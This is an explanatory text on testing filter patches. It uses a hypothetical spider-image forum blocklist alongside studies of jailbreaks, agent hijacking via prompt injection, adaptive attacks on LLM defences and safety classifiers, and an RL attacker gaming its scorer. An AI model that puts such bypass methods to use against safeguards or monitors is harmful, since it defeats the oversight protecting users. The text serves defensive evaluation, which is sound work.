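Suppose the forum receives 100,000 requests a day and 200 of them are for a spider. The operator compares two patches. The narrow one adds the 25 phrasings as literal phrases, and the broad one also blocks "web" and "eight-legged".

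| Per day | Narrow patch | Broad patch |
|---|---|---|
| Spider requests stopped, of 200 | 170 (85%) | 180 (90%) |
| Innocent requests stopped, of 99,800 | 130 (0.13%) | 820 (0.82%) |
| All requests stopped | 300 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 57% | 18% |

Precision is the share of stopped requests that really sought a spider:

$$\frac{170}{170+130} \approx 57\% \qquad\qquad \frac{180}{180+820} = 18\%$$

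The broad patch stops ten more spider requests and 690 more innocent ones:

$$\frac{820-130}{180-170} = 69$$

The patched filter therefore blocks 69 more innocent requests for each additional spider request it catches. A random sample of 50 of the 700 additional blocked requests would contain, on average, less than one request for a spider.

There are 499 innocent requests for every one that seeks a spider, so stopping 0.82% of the innocent ones means stopping about four for every spider request received. A test set with equal numbers of both would hide this problem. With 200 of each, the broad patch would stop 180 spider requests and one or two innocent ones, for a precision of about 99%.

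We learn much less from the comparison about the spiders that still get through. The narrow patch misses 30 spiders a day among the 99,700 requests it passes, so a sample of 1,000 passed requests would probably contain none. We can list the number of misses in the table only because the example is invented.

The broad patch is worthwhile if one more spider does as much harm as 69 refusals. The operator decides that it doesn't and chooses the narrow patch. Someone filtering for something much worse than a spider could reasonably choose the broad one.

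It helps to set a limit on how much the blocklist may remove before looking at the results. To remove discussion of misaligned AI from training data, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) aimed for a blocklist that would catch all 230 labelled examples and remove less than 10% of the data. The final list also caught articles on software, ecology and military matters. On the spider forum, a 10% limit would allow 10,000 refusals a day, so the forum needs a far lower limit.

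### Whose text the filter stops

The totals also don't show how the refusals are distributed among members. Most members would never notice a ban on "web", but someone who designs websites would run into it constantly. Real blocklists have had far more serious effects of this kind.

In 2021, The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* reported on 62 terms related to social and racial justice. Four advocacy groups had suggested the terms, and the reporters had removed ambiguous ones. Google at first wholly or partly blocked advertisers from searching for 20 of the 62. The blocked terms included "Black power" but not "White power". Google also blocked "Muslim fashion" but allowed "Christian fashion". Videos on these subjects stayed on YouTube, but their makers could lose advertising income.

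When the reporters presented these contradictions, Google added entries to the blocklist rather than removing any. It blocked "White power" and several similar phrases, and then 32 more of the 62 terms, including "Black excellence" and "antiracism", which brought the share blocked to 83.9%. A spokesperson did not dispute the findings but would not explain the additions. Google also made the portal respond to newly blocked terms exactly as it did to a search with no results, so outsiders could no longer tell what the list contained. An operator who sees only that a list is inconsistent can always make it consistent by adding words, without counting the innocent uses those words have.

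Developers have also used blocklists to filter the text that language models learn from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training models. Its makers had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. In a sample of 100,000 discarded pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other pages concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

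The researchers also sorted the pages by dialect, using a statistical model of word use. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers could not check who wrote the pages, so these figures describe only dialects. They recommended against using blocklists to build such collections.

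Later studies tested the same list on newer web pages. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of that gap comes from text the list was meant to remove, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The newest study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that the list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages are high because the study counted only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they show the difference between groups but not how much ordinary text the list removes. Two student annotators who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged.

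The list is still in use, sometimes with a milder rule. For a German and English language model, *From Data to Device* (2026) removed a text only if the proportion of listed words in it exceeded a limit. This rule may keep a long medical article with one listed word, but it wouldn't help the spider forum, where one word in a short request is enough to produce a spider.

### Looking after the list

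The word list used to filter C4 began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. A wrongly listed word in autocomplete makes someone type a few more letters, but in C4 it removed whole pages. If the list had noted the purpose of each entry, C4's makers would have had a reason to reconsider the entries.

The forum's operator therefore records why each entry is on the list. The note for "orb-weaver" gives the date, tries 34 and 35 from the search log, and the number of innocent requests the entry stopped in the sample. The note for "spiders" gives try 31 and lists "a garden without spiders" as a known mistake. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends publishing such lists with figures on how often they flag text about different groups. A small forum may prefer to keep its list private, but the operator can still collect the figures.

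Every few months, the operator reads a sample of the requests each entry has blocked, and removes or narrows the entries that mostly block innocent ones. An entry that has blocked nothing needs less attention, because it does no harm and members may have learned to avoid the word.

The narrow patch becomes version 2 of the filter. Its 29 entries are the original four and the 25 new phrases. Like version 1, it matches whole words and ignores case. The operator keeps a copy of version 1 so the forum can restore it within minutes if the new entries cause trouble, and can later run both versions on the same requests.

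## Why repeating the old attacks does not check the patch

Once version 2 is running, the operator can resubmit the 60 tries that produced a spider in the first search, and the filter now blocks them all. These made up 15% of the tries in that search, but blocking them does not show that the patch has cut the bypass rate from 15% to zero.

Programmers call this kind of re-run a regression test. It repeats the inputs that caused known failures, to confirm that those failures have stopped and have not come back. The forum should run one, but it doesn't test wordings that the search missed. Version 2 gets a perfect score on it even though 30 requests a day for a spider still get past the filter.

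### The argument step by step

The phrasings that can get a spider past version 1 fall into two groups. B contains the 25 that the search found. R contains the ones it missed, which the operator cannot list or count.

The operator made the patch by copying the 25 phrasings onto the blocklist. Each of the 60 successful tries contains one of them, so version 2 must block all 60. The re-run therefore produces no bypasses, whether R is empty or contains ten thousand phrasings.

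Statisticians measure how far a result should change someone's mind with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. For the re-run it is:

$$\frac{P(\text{no bypass in the re-run} \mid R \text{ is empty})}{P(\text{no bypass in the re-run} \mid R \text{ is huge})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The ratio here is 1, so the odds stay the same. An operator who thought there was an even chance that R was empty should still think so after the re-run, no matter how many times they repeat it.

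A fresh search uses tries that did not shape the patch, so it can turn out well or badly. The residual bypass rate, *p*, is the chance that one more try from a given search finds a bypass in the patched filter. If the tries are independent, the chance that 400 of them find nothing is:

$$P(\text{no bypass in 400 fresh tries}) = (1-p)^{400}$$

The table compares the two tests for five possible values of *p*.

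| Residual bypass rate | Bypasses found by re-running the 60 tries | Chance that 400 fresh tries find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 67% |
| 0.3% | 0 | 30% |
| 1% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 3% | 0 | about 1 in 200,000 |

Suppose the operator begins by thinking that rates of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely. If a fresh search then finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{0.999^{400}}{0.99^{400}} \approx \frac{0.670}{0.018} \approx 37$$

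The odds move from even to 37 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, a probability of about 97%. A clean re-run of the old attacks would leave them even, so a report of "no bypasses in 400 tries" is hard to interpret if it omits where the tries came from.

The ratio of 1 applies only to R. A clean re-run is useful for confirming that the operator saved the new entries. If the operator had forgotten, the forum would still be running version 1 and the re-run would produce dozens of spiders.

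There is also a small exception if the operator re-runs all 400 tries. Of the 80 that passed version 1 without producing a spider, a few may produce one now because the generator's pictures vary. Those would be new bypasses, but they are a poor sample of R because each has already failed once to produce a spider.

The patch was still worth making. About half of the 25 phrasings turned up repeatedly in the search, so many members would probably have found them too.

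### When the patch is a general rule

The argument is strongest for a literal patch like version 2. Suppose the search had found ten respellings, such as "sp1der", and the operator had written a normalisation step to undo them instead of listing them. The step might miss some of the ten, so re-running them would check whether the operator wrote it correctly. The step would also block some respellings in R.

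The old bypasses can then give some information about R, provided the operator keeps a few of them aside. Say the operator writes the rule after reading five of the respellings and tests it on the other five. A rule that catches 90% of all respellings would stop all five with a probability of 59%, while a rule that catches only half would do so with a probability of 3%:

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.5^5} \approx \frac{0.59}{0.031} \approx 19$$

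If the rule stops all five respellings, that is fairly good evidence that the better rule works against respellings. It is not evidence about whether the filter would stop a description such as "the eight-legged animal that spins webs".

This works only once. If the rule misses "5pider", the operator will add a step that turns 5 into "s" and run the test again. The corrected rule stops all five, but the operator has fitted it to them, so the ratio falls back towards 1. To learn anything more, the operator needs respellings that they did not use to write or correct the rule.

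Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, simulated a blocklist with approximate matching. They used ten datasets, including one of spam emails and one of network traffic. Each item in the datasets is a row of numbers. A simulated attacker made 1,000 probes of a classifier to learn which rows it accepted, then generated 2,000 attacks. The defender put all 2,000 on the blocklist, which also stopped any row within a set distance of a listed one. The attacker, unaware of the list, generated 2,000 more attacks by the same method.

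The blocklist stopped fewer of the later attacks when they were more varied. One method kept its attacks close to rows that had already got through, and the blocklist stopped about 45% of those attacks on average. The other method used the probes to train a copy of the classifier, then spread its attacks widely over everything the copy accepted. The blocklist stopped none of these attacks on eight of the ten datasets. A re-run of the original 2,000 attacks would have shown a perfect result on all ten datasets, because each attack is at distance zero from its own blocklist entry.

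In the spam data, the blocklist failed because it covered a distance of about 0.76 around each entry, while the more varied attacks lay about 2.0 from their five nearest neighbours on average. A larger distance would have stopped more legitimate emails.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. It counted an attack as successful if the classifier accepted it, which is only the first of the two conditions for a bypass. It did not check that an email with those numbers would still work as spam. A real spammer has to keep the sales message, just as a member of the spider forum has to keep the spider, so real attacks can vary less.

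### What a regression test catches

A literal patch is guaranteed to block the phrasings in B only if its entries are on the list, spelled correctly and in use. The operator might type "orb-waever", or save the new list to a test copy of the filter and forget to update the live one. A colleague might later delete "orb-weaver" because it looks obscure. If the forum goes back to version 1 during an emergency, it may keep using that version for months.

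A change elsewhere in the software can also undo a fix to the blocklist. If an update removes hyphens from requests but not from blocklist entries, "orb-weaver" in a request becomes "orbweaver" and no longer matches the entry "orb-weaver".

A regression test catches all of these mistakes and takes very little work. The operator sends only one short request for each of the 25 phrasings. If the filter blocks the request, that phrasing passes the test, so the generator doesn't have to draw anything and nobody has to judge a picture. The same run can include some innocent requests that the filter must let through, such as "a spiderwort in bloom".

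Adding entries to a word list cannot unblock anything, so the test matters most after the operator deletes an entry, adds an exception or changes the normalisation. It is also worth running after a vendor's update.

Public complaints about Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, show how a phrase can remain unblocked after someone reports it. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested the generator and spent about three months reporting harmful images to the company. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. His letters and an internal post from February, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), list several prompts, including "pro choice", "car accident" and a request for teenagers playing with assault rifles.

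Two days later, the generator was refusing "pro choice", "pro life", "four twenty" and the request for armed teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* adds that Microsoft blocked the misspelling "pro choce", so the patch went at least a little beyond the reported wording.

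But the prompt "car accident" could still produce bodies with "mutated faces", according to the news site Neowin, which cited the broadcaster CNBC. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* also cites CNBC and mentions pools of blood.

Jones's letter to the FTC objected that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman, not that it produced blood. His February post said the generator was fairly good at detecting blood. Still, anyone who re-ran the prompts in his complaint after the patch would have seen that the generator accepted "car accident" and could draw something objectionable.

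CNBC also asked for an "automobile accident" and got images of women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars, the same fault Jones had reported. Re-running his prompts would not have revealed this, because none of them used that synonym.

The writer at Windows Central then found that Copilot refused the prompt "automobile accident" but produced the picture when asked "can you generate an image of an automobile accident". A filter that blocks only exact matches would behave this way. But the writer tried each wording only once, so the difference could also be chance.

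Microsoft may have left "car accident" unblocked on purpose, since a driving instructor, for instance, might want such a picture. A regression test can't determine whether a phrase should be blocked, but it shows the operator which reported phrases still need a decision.

Microsoft seems to have had no reliable way to track reported prompts. Jones describes sending his reports to a shared email address that issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office behind the address did not forward reports about the product to its team. A list of reported prompts, with the latest re-run result beside each, would have been better.

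### Google's blocklist of hate terms

Besides the social justice terms discussed earlier, The Markup's reporters tested Google's blocks on hate terms. In November 2020 they submitted 86 hate-related terms to the same advertising portal, and Google blocked only 28. *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021) gives the results, and *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* explains the method.

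Seventeen of the blocked terms were phrases of two or more words. When the reporters removed the spaces, the portal offered a full set of videos for ten of them and a partial response for three more. Three stayed clearly blocked, and one returned nothing. Plurals and changed endings also got past some blocks. Google could evidently match more broadly, because it blocked any search that contained "Nazi", even inside a longer word.

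The reporters told Google what they had found, and after each of its two rounds of fixes they checked the list again.

| Date of check | Blocked, of 86 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 28 | 58 |
| After Google's first fix | 72 | 14 |
| After Google's second fix | 83 | 3 |

This regression test worked as intended, because it showed that the fix was incomplete. Google had the findings and had announced that its teams had "addressed the issue", but about one term in six was still open. Google closed 11 of those only after the reporters asked about them.

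The reporters also resubmitted the ten run-together spellings that had worked in November, according to the list of results on the methods page and the files that The Markup published with it. Google had blocked nine. The tenth, "Whitepill", still brought up videos, although Google blocked the same phrase written as two words. A rule that ignored spaces would have caught all ten, so Google had probably added the spellings one by one.

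The published results include no new variants of the 44 terms that Google blocked in its first fix, such as plurals or run-together forms. The re-run therefore shows that Google fixed nearly everything the reporters had flagged, but not whether the 44 new blocks were as easy to get around as the original 28.

Google also made that harder to find out by making the new blocks look like searches with no results, as it did with the social justice terms. This affects a fresh search much more than a re-run. Google has almost certainly blocked a term that brought up videos in November and nothing in March, but if an untried term brings up nothing, there may just be no matching videos. Outsiders could still find terms that Google had not blocked, but they could no longer measure what share of a new list it had blocked.

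### Software patches that stopped the first attack

Researchers in software security have measured what happens when someone attacks patched software again. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not, and an exploit is an input that takes advantage of it. Programmers often repair a vulnerability after seeing one exploit, then check the repair by running that exploit again.

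In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested this check on 101 known vulnerabilities in programs written in C, C++ and Java. One AI agent wrote an exploit, and a second agent changed the program until the exploit no longer worked. The first agent then attacked the patched program, looking for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. It found one in 41 of the 101 runs, although all 41 patches had passed the re-run of the first exploit.

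After each success, the second agent patched the program again and the first agent made another attempt, for up to four rounds.

| Round | Patched programs attacked | Share in which a new exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% |

Fixing one more vulnerability did not make the next one harder to find. But the later groups are small and contain only the programs that had failed in every earlier round, which were probably the hardest to repair. In four runs, the agent was still finding new exploits when the last round ended.

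The 41% is an upper limit in one respect. The researchers' software confirmed that each new exploit worked and did not repeat an old one, but it could not determine whether the exploit differed in substance. Some may have differed from an old exploit only as "orb weaver" differs from "orb-weaver". The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. With three other models, the share of runs with a new exploit was between 31% and 47%.

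Iranmanesh and colleagues also examined patches from LoopRepair, an earlier system that accepts a patch once the original crashing input no longer causes a crash. LoopRepair accepted a patch for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. The researchers then ran held-out attacks, which they had kept from the repair system and used only for scoring. These tests gave usable results for 39 of the vulnerabilities, and LoopRepair had stopped every held-out attack on only ten of them.

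Human programmers leave gaps too. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers had exploits that still worked after the official fix. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives and must keep the unpacked files inside a chosen folder. In 2016 its maintainers added a check that each file's path began with that folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared only characters, so it would treat a neighbouring folder called "photos2" as part of "photos". Substring matching has the same weakness when it finds "spider" in "spiderwort". The maintainers corrected the check more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the folder's name. During those nine years, re-running the reported attack would not have revealed the gap.

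Iranmanesh and colleagues still kept every old exploit and reran them all at the end, because a later change to a program can reopen an earlier hole. They also stopped the patching agent from editing or deleting the stored exploits, since it could otherwise have passed the test by removing them. The forum could take the same precaution by having someone other than the blocklist's editor maintain the regression test.

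In a second study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and defend five software environments over repeated rounds. In 117 rounds the defending agent changed the code before the attacking agent responded, and the attacker won 115 of them. This result is far more lopsided than the first study's and needs more caution. The attacker could read each patch, so its attacks were adaptive, meaning designed against the particular defence in place.

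However, the rounds were not independent. The agents kept working on the same evolving software in the same sessions, so one weak defence could lose many times in a row. The attacker also won a round if the defender's patch broke the program or failed to build. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were new attacks on patches that had stopped the previous attack.

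Another result from Heldt and colleagues is closer to the question. They looked at 524 periods between code changes in which the original exploit no longer worked and they had results for at least one other exploit. Another exploit worked in 92 of the periods, or about 18%. The periods were not independent either, and some fell in the middle of a repair. The figure also depends on which other exploits the researchers had, while the agents in P2PATCH could look for new ones.

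Neither 18% nor 41% is a usable estimate for the spider forum. A software vulnerability often has a single cause, and a good patch removes it, which also stops attacks that nobody has tried. In P2PATCH, patches that an agent wrote from only a description of the flaw, without seeing an exploit, blocked 78% of the held-out attacks on average. The filter entry "orb-weaver" blocks only held-out phrasings that contain that word, so a literal word patch should let through more untried attacks than a typical software patch does.

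The attackers also differ. The agents in both studies could read the program's code, while a forum member sees only a refusal or a picture. But writing a new exploit takes considerable skill, whereas a forum member can find a new word for a spider in a field guide within a minute. The operator can learn the net effect of these differences on the forum only from new tries against version 2.

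## Running a fresh search on the patched filter

To find out what version 2 still lets through, the operator has to run a fresh search, using attempts that the patch was not based on. New sentences containing the old phrasings do not count as fresh attempts, because version 2 blocks those too.

### Four kinds of fresh search

The table lists four ways to get new tries, roughly from weakest to strongest.

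| Kind | What the forum does | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| New draws | repeats the first search's method with new random choices from the same four sources | wordings the first search missed by chance |
| New method | asks a language model to describe photographs of spiders without naming them | wordings the old sources never supply |
| New people | hires testers who had no part in the first search | ideas the first testers never had |
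| Informed search | shows testers the blocklist and the result of each try before they choose the next | gaps in the patch, such as the plural "orb-weavers" |

The forum runs both new draws and an informed search. New draws usually find the fewest bypasses, but the operator can compare only their success rate directly with the first search's 15%, because only the filter has changed. An informed search, a form of adaptive attack, gives a better idea of what a determined member could do.

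The choice of search method can greatly change the result. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading AI models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as cybersecurity.

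On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (2%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the expert-guided ones (46%). On Grok 4.5, the figures were 63 (6%) and 385 (77%). Neither method found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing with random attacks alone would have made Gemini look far safer than it was.

### Attacks written for the defence

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has compared old attacks with new ones on the same system. An AI agent that handles someone's email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Security researchers call this agent hijacking or prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

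The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the agent's tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the testers had not used to develop them.

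In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models in a similar way. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text make the forbidden answer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores its attempts receive.
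- Evolutionary search keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them.
- Human testers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported rates near zero. For example, the reported rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 2%, but the evolutionary search reached 96%.

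The 96% and 15% figures are not directly comparable. In the tests on agents, the search had up to 800 tries at each scenario, and 96% is the share of scenarios in which it eventually succeeded. The forum's 15% is the success rate of a single try.

Four of the 12 defences were trained classifiers that screen text, so they are the closest to the forum's filter. The evolutionary search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. However, the search had access to each classifier's confidence score, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. A word list doesn't show this, because a request either matches an entry or doesn't.

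The search also succeeded more often when it had information about the defence. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute request, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of hijacking. With one model, the search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of how MELON worked, and in 95% with a full description.

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, but the other two scored below the search. The contestants' advantage seems to have come largely from their number and variety, so a forum that wants new people for its fresh search should hire several.

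### Held-out attacks and a renewed attack

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Defense-as-Skill* that more protection survived. They built SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents that load "skills", reusable packages of instructions and scripts. A malicious skill might make an agent copy private files while it works on a harmless task. SkillSonar consists of written instructions for the agent to check each risky action against the user's request. A program repeatedly revised these instructions in response to successful attacks, much as the forum's operator revised the blocklist.

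The researchers first tested the finished guard with held-out attacks, which they had created earlier but had not used to revise the guard. They then ran their attacking program again, this time against the finished guard. The program had three rounds to improve its attacks using feedback from a judge. It had the same settings and budget as in a run against an unguarded agent.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, without and with the guard.

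| What the malicious skill does | Held-out attacks | Renewed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks private data | 67.7% → 6.2% | 43.3% → 8.3% |
| Runs unsafe code | 48.6% → 5.7% | 33.3% → 10.0% |
| Exceeds its permissions | 59.4% → 14.5% | 55.0% → 26.7% |
| Wastes computing resources | 61.3% → 11.3% | 45.0% → 26.7% |
| Makes unwanted lasting changes | 36.7% → 18.3% | 31.1% → 13.3% |
| Misdescribes itself or hides instructions | 41.2% → 5.9% | 53.3% → 43.3% |

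Held-out attacks cannot replace a fresh search, as the last row shows. There, the guard stopped about 86% of the held-out attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only about 19% when the attack was renewed. The guard did much better at protecting private data, even though the program that revised it had never used an attack of that kind. Over all six rows, the renewed attack's success rate fell by about half, from 45.1% to 22.9%.

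Held-out attacks are new to whoever makes the patch, but attackers wrote them before the patch existed and so could not respond to it. If the forum had set aside 100 of its first 400 tries, those 100 would not have shown what people try once "orb-weaver" stops working.

The SkillSonar result does not contradict *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a well-equipped attacker could break each defence, allowing hundreds of tries. Yang, Miao and colleagues measured how much their guard helped against a fixed and much smaller effort. They also tested their own guard, so an outside team might have found more ways past it.

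### The budget and the testers

The second search should have at least as many tries as the first, because a smaller search may find fewer bypasses even if the patch did nothing. If 3% of tries would still get past the filter, a search of 40 tries has a 30% chance of finding no bypasses, while a search of 400 would almost certainly find at least one. A successful patch also makes bypasses rarer, so the operator may need more tries than before to find enough of them to study.

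The forum should also draw the same number of pictures per try in both searches, since the generator may draw a spider on the second request after failing on the first. CAISI saw this effect when it repeated the same attacks on an AI agent. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the forum drew one picture per try in the first search and five in the second, version 2 would look worse than it is.

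Someone other than the person who wrote the patch should choose the tries. A person who has just added 25 phrases will tend to think of similar wordings, and would prefer the search to find nothing. For new draws, a colleague can run the lottery that picks the sources and collect the wordings without showing them to the operator.

However, Nasr and colleagues recommend that the makers of a defence spend some time trying to break it themselves, because they often know its weaknesses best. The forum's operator can do this in a separate search. Any bypass the operator finds is as real as anyone else's, but finding none is weak evidence that the patch works.

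AI companies have brought in outside testers for this purpose. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers from both organizations attacked several successive versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models, before and after release. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during testing so that the testers could examine others separately. This resembles an informed search of the spider filter, except that the testers had far more information than a blocklist provides.

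In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other attacks.

CAISI researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The announcement does not include the number of attempts or the success rates in these tests, so readers cannot work out how much the patch changed. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit new bypasses, and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often.

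### Planting known bypasses

If a fresh search finds nothing, the filter may have few gaps left or the search may be poor at finding them. The operator can tell which by planting bypasses in a test copy of version 2. The operator deletes ten of the 25 new blocklist entries from the copy, gives it to the searchers without telling them about the deletions, and counts how many of the ten phrasings they rediscover.

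Suppose the searchers find eight of the ten. If five unknown bypasses were still open, and each was as easy to find as a planted one, the search would miss all five only about once in 3,000 times. If the searchers find only two of the ten, it would miss all five about a third of the time:

$$0.2^5 \approx 0.0003 \qquad\qquad 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If the search finds eight of the ten, a clean result elsewhere is more credible. If it finds only two, the search was too weak, and the operator should improve it before trusting the result. Because ten is a small sample, a search that finds eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so scores of five or six are hard to interpret.

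The same search can also measure version 2. A success that contains one of the ten deleted phrases counts only towards the control, because version 2 would have blocked it. Any other success is a bypass of version 2. The deletions apply only to the test copy, so forum members are never exposed to the planted gaps.

The operator has to choose the ten carefully. The forum plants five phrasings that turned up only once in the first search and five that turned up more often. A phrasing that appears on average once in 400 tries has a 63% chance of turning up in another 400, while one that appears four times has a 98% chance. A search as good as the first should therefore rediscover about eight:

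$$5 \times 0.63 + 5 \times 0.98 \approx 8$$

This is slightly optimistic, since some of the phrasings that appeared once were probably lucky finds. The first search also found all ten, so the control cannot show whether the new search would find anything more obscure. The operator could ask a spider expert for a few unusual descriptions, check that the generator draws spiders from them, and plant those as well.

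Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, used planted flaws to check tests of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Attacks on them make tiny changes to a picture that cause the classifier to mislabel it. The researchers took 13 published defences and modified each one to guarantee that every test picture had at least one such change. They then ran the attack that each defence's own authors had used to test it. An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of the pictures.

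For 11 of the 13 defences, the original attack failed this check. One attack succeeded on only 4% of the pictures, partly because of a programming error. After the researchers corrected the error and gave the attack more steps, it found a planted flaw every time. When they ran the corrected attack on the real defence, the defence labelled at most 1% of pictures correctly, compared with the 60% originally reported under attack.

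The other two original evaluations were also flawed but passed the check. In one, random changes to the pictures found more than three quarters of the planted flaws, so the check was probably too easy. Planting the word "spiders" on the spider forum would have the same problem, because almost anyone would find it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend comparing the attack with a random search of similar size. The forum could similarly count how many planted phrasings someone finds in 20 minutes with a thesaurus. If that person finds eight, finding eight in a full search is weak evidence that the full search is thorough.

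### Two searches of version 2

The forum runs its fresh search on the test copy, drawing 400 new tries from the same four sources as before, with one picture for each request that passes. The search finds eight of the ten planted phrasings. Apart from those, 11 of the 400 tries get a spider past version 2.

The informed search also has 400 tries, but the testers have read all 29 entries on the real blocklist and see each result before choosing the next try. They find 36 bypasses. This search has no planted phrasings, which matter mainly when a search finds little.

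| Search | Filter | Successes in 400 tries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | version 1 | 60 | 15% |
| New draws | version 2 | 11 | 2.75% |
| Informed search | version 2 | 36 | 9% |

By the measure of new draws, the patch cut the success rate by about four fifths.

The operator should not compare the informed search's 9% with the first search's 15%, because both the filter and the search method changed. To learn how much the patch hinders informed testers, the forum would also have to show version 1's four entries to a similar group and let them attack that version. Yang, Miao and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running the same attacking program with and without their guard.

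The result of the informed search also depends on how the forum counts successes. A tester who reads "orb-weaver" on the list will soon guess that "orb-weavers" passes and could then repeat it hundreds of times, so the forum counts each successful phrasing only once. Of the 36 successful phrasings, 20 are plurals or unhyphenated versions of listed entries, and most of the others are descriptions. A member who had read the list could keep reusing one plural and would succeed far more often than 9% of the time.

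Those 20 bypasses also suggest that turning every spider name on the list into a pattern would be a better repair than adding 20 more phrases. The new version would then need its own fresh search.

Someone should check the successes by hand, particularly after an automated search. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes earned high scores by exploiting the scoring method without breaking the defence. If the forum used a program to judge the results, a guided search could similarly produce pictures that the program wrongly labels as spiders.

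### If a determined attacker always wins

Testing the filter is worthwhile even though someone with unlimited time will probably always find a bypass. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 AI models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, and the spider forum's filter is no more likely to withstand unlimited attempts.

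But most people do not have unlimited time, and the models in that contest differed sharply in how many attacks worked. An operator can measure such differences by the number of tries, the hours or the money a searcher needs to get past the filter once. If that figure rises after a patch, the patch has helped, even though the filter can still fail.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the time it took to find universal jailbreaks for two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so a test that recorded only whether each system broke would have rated these two equal. Because the systems were different, the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one patch.

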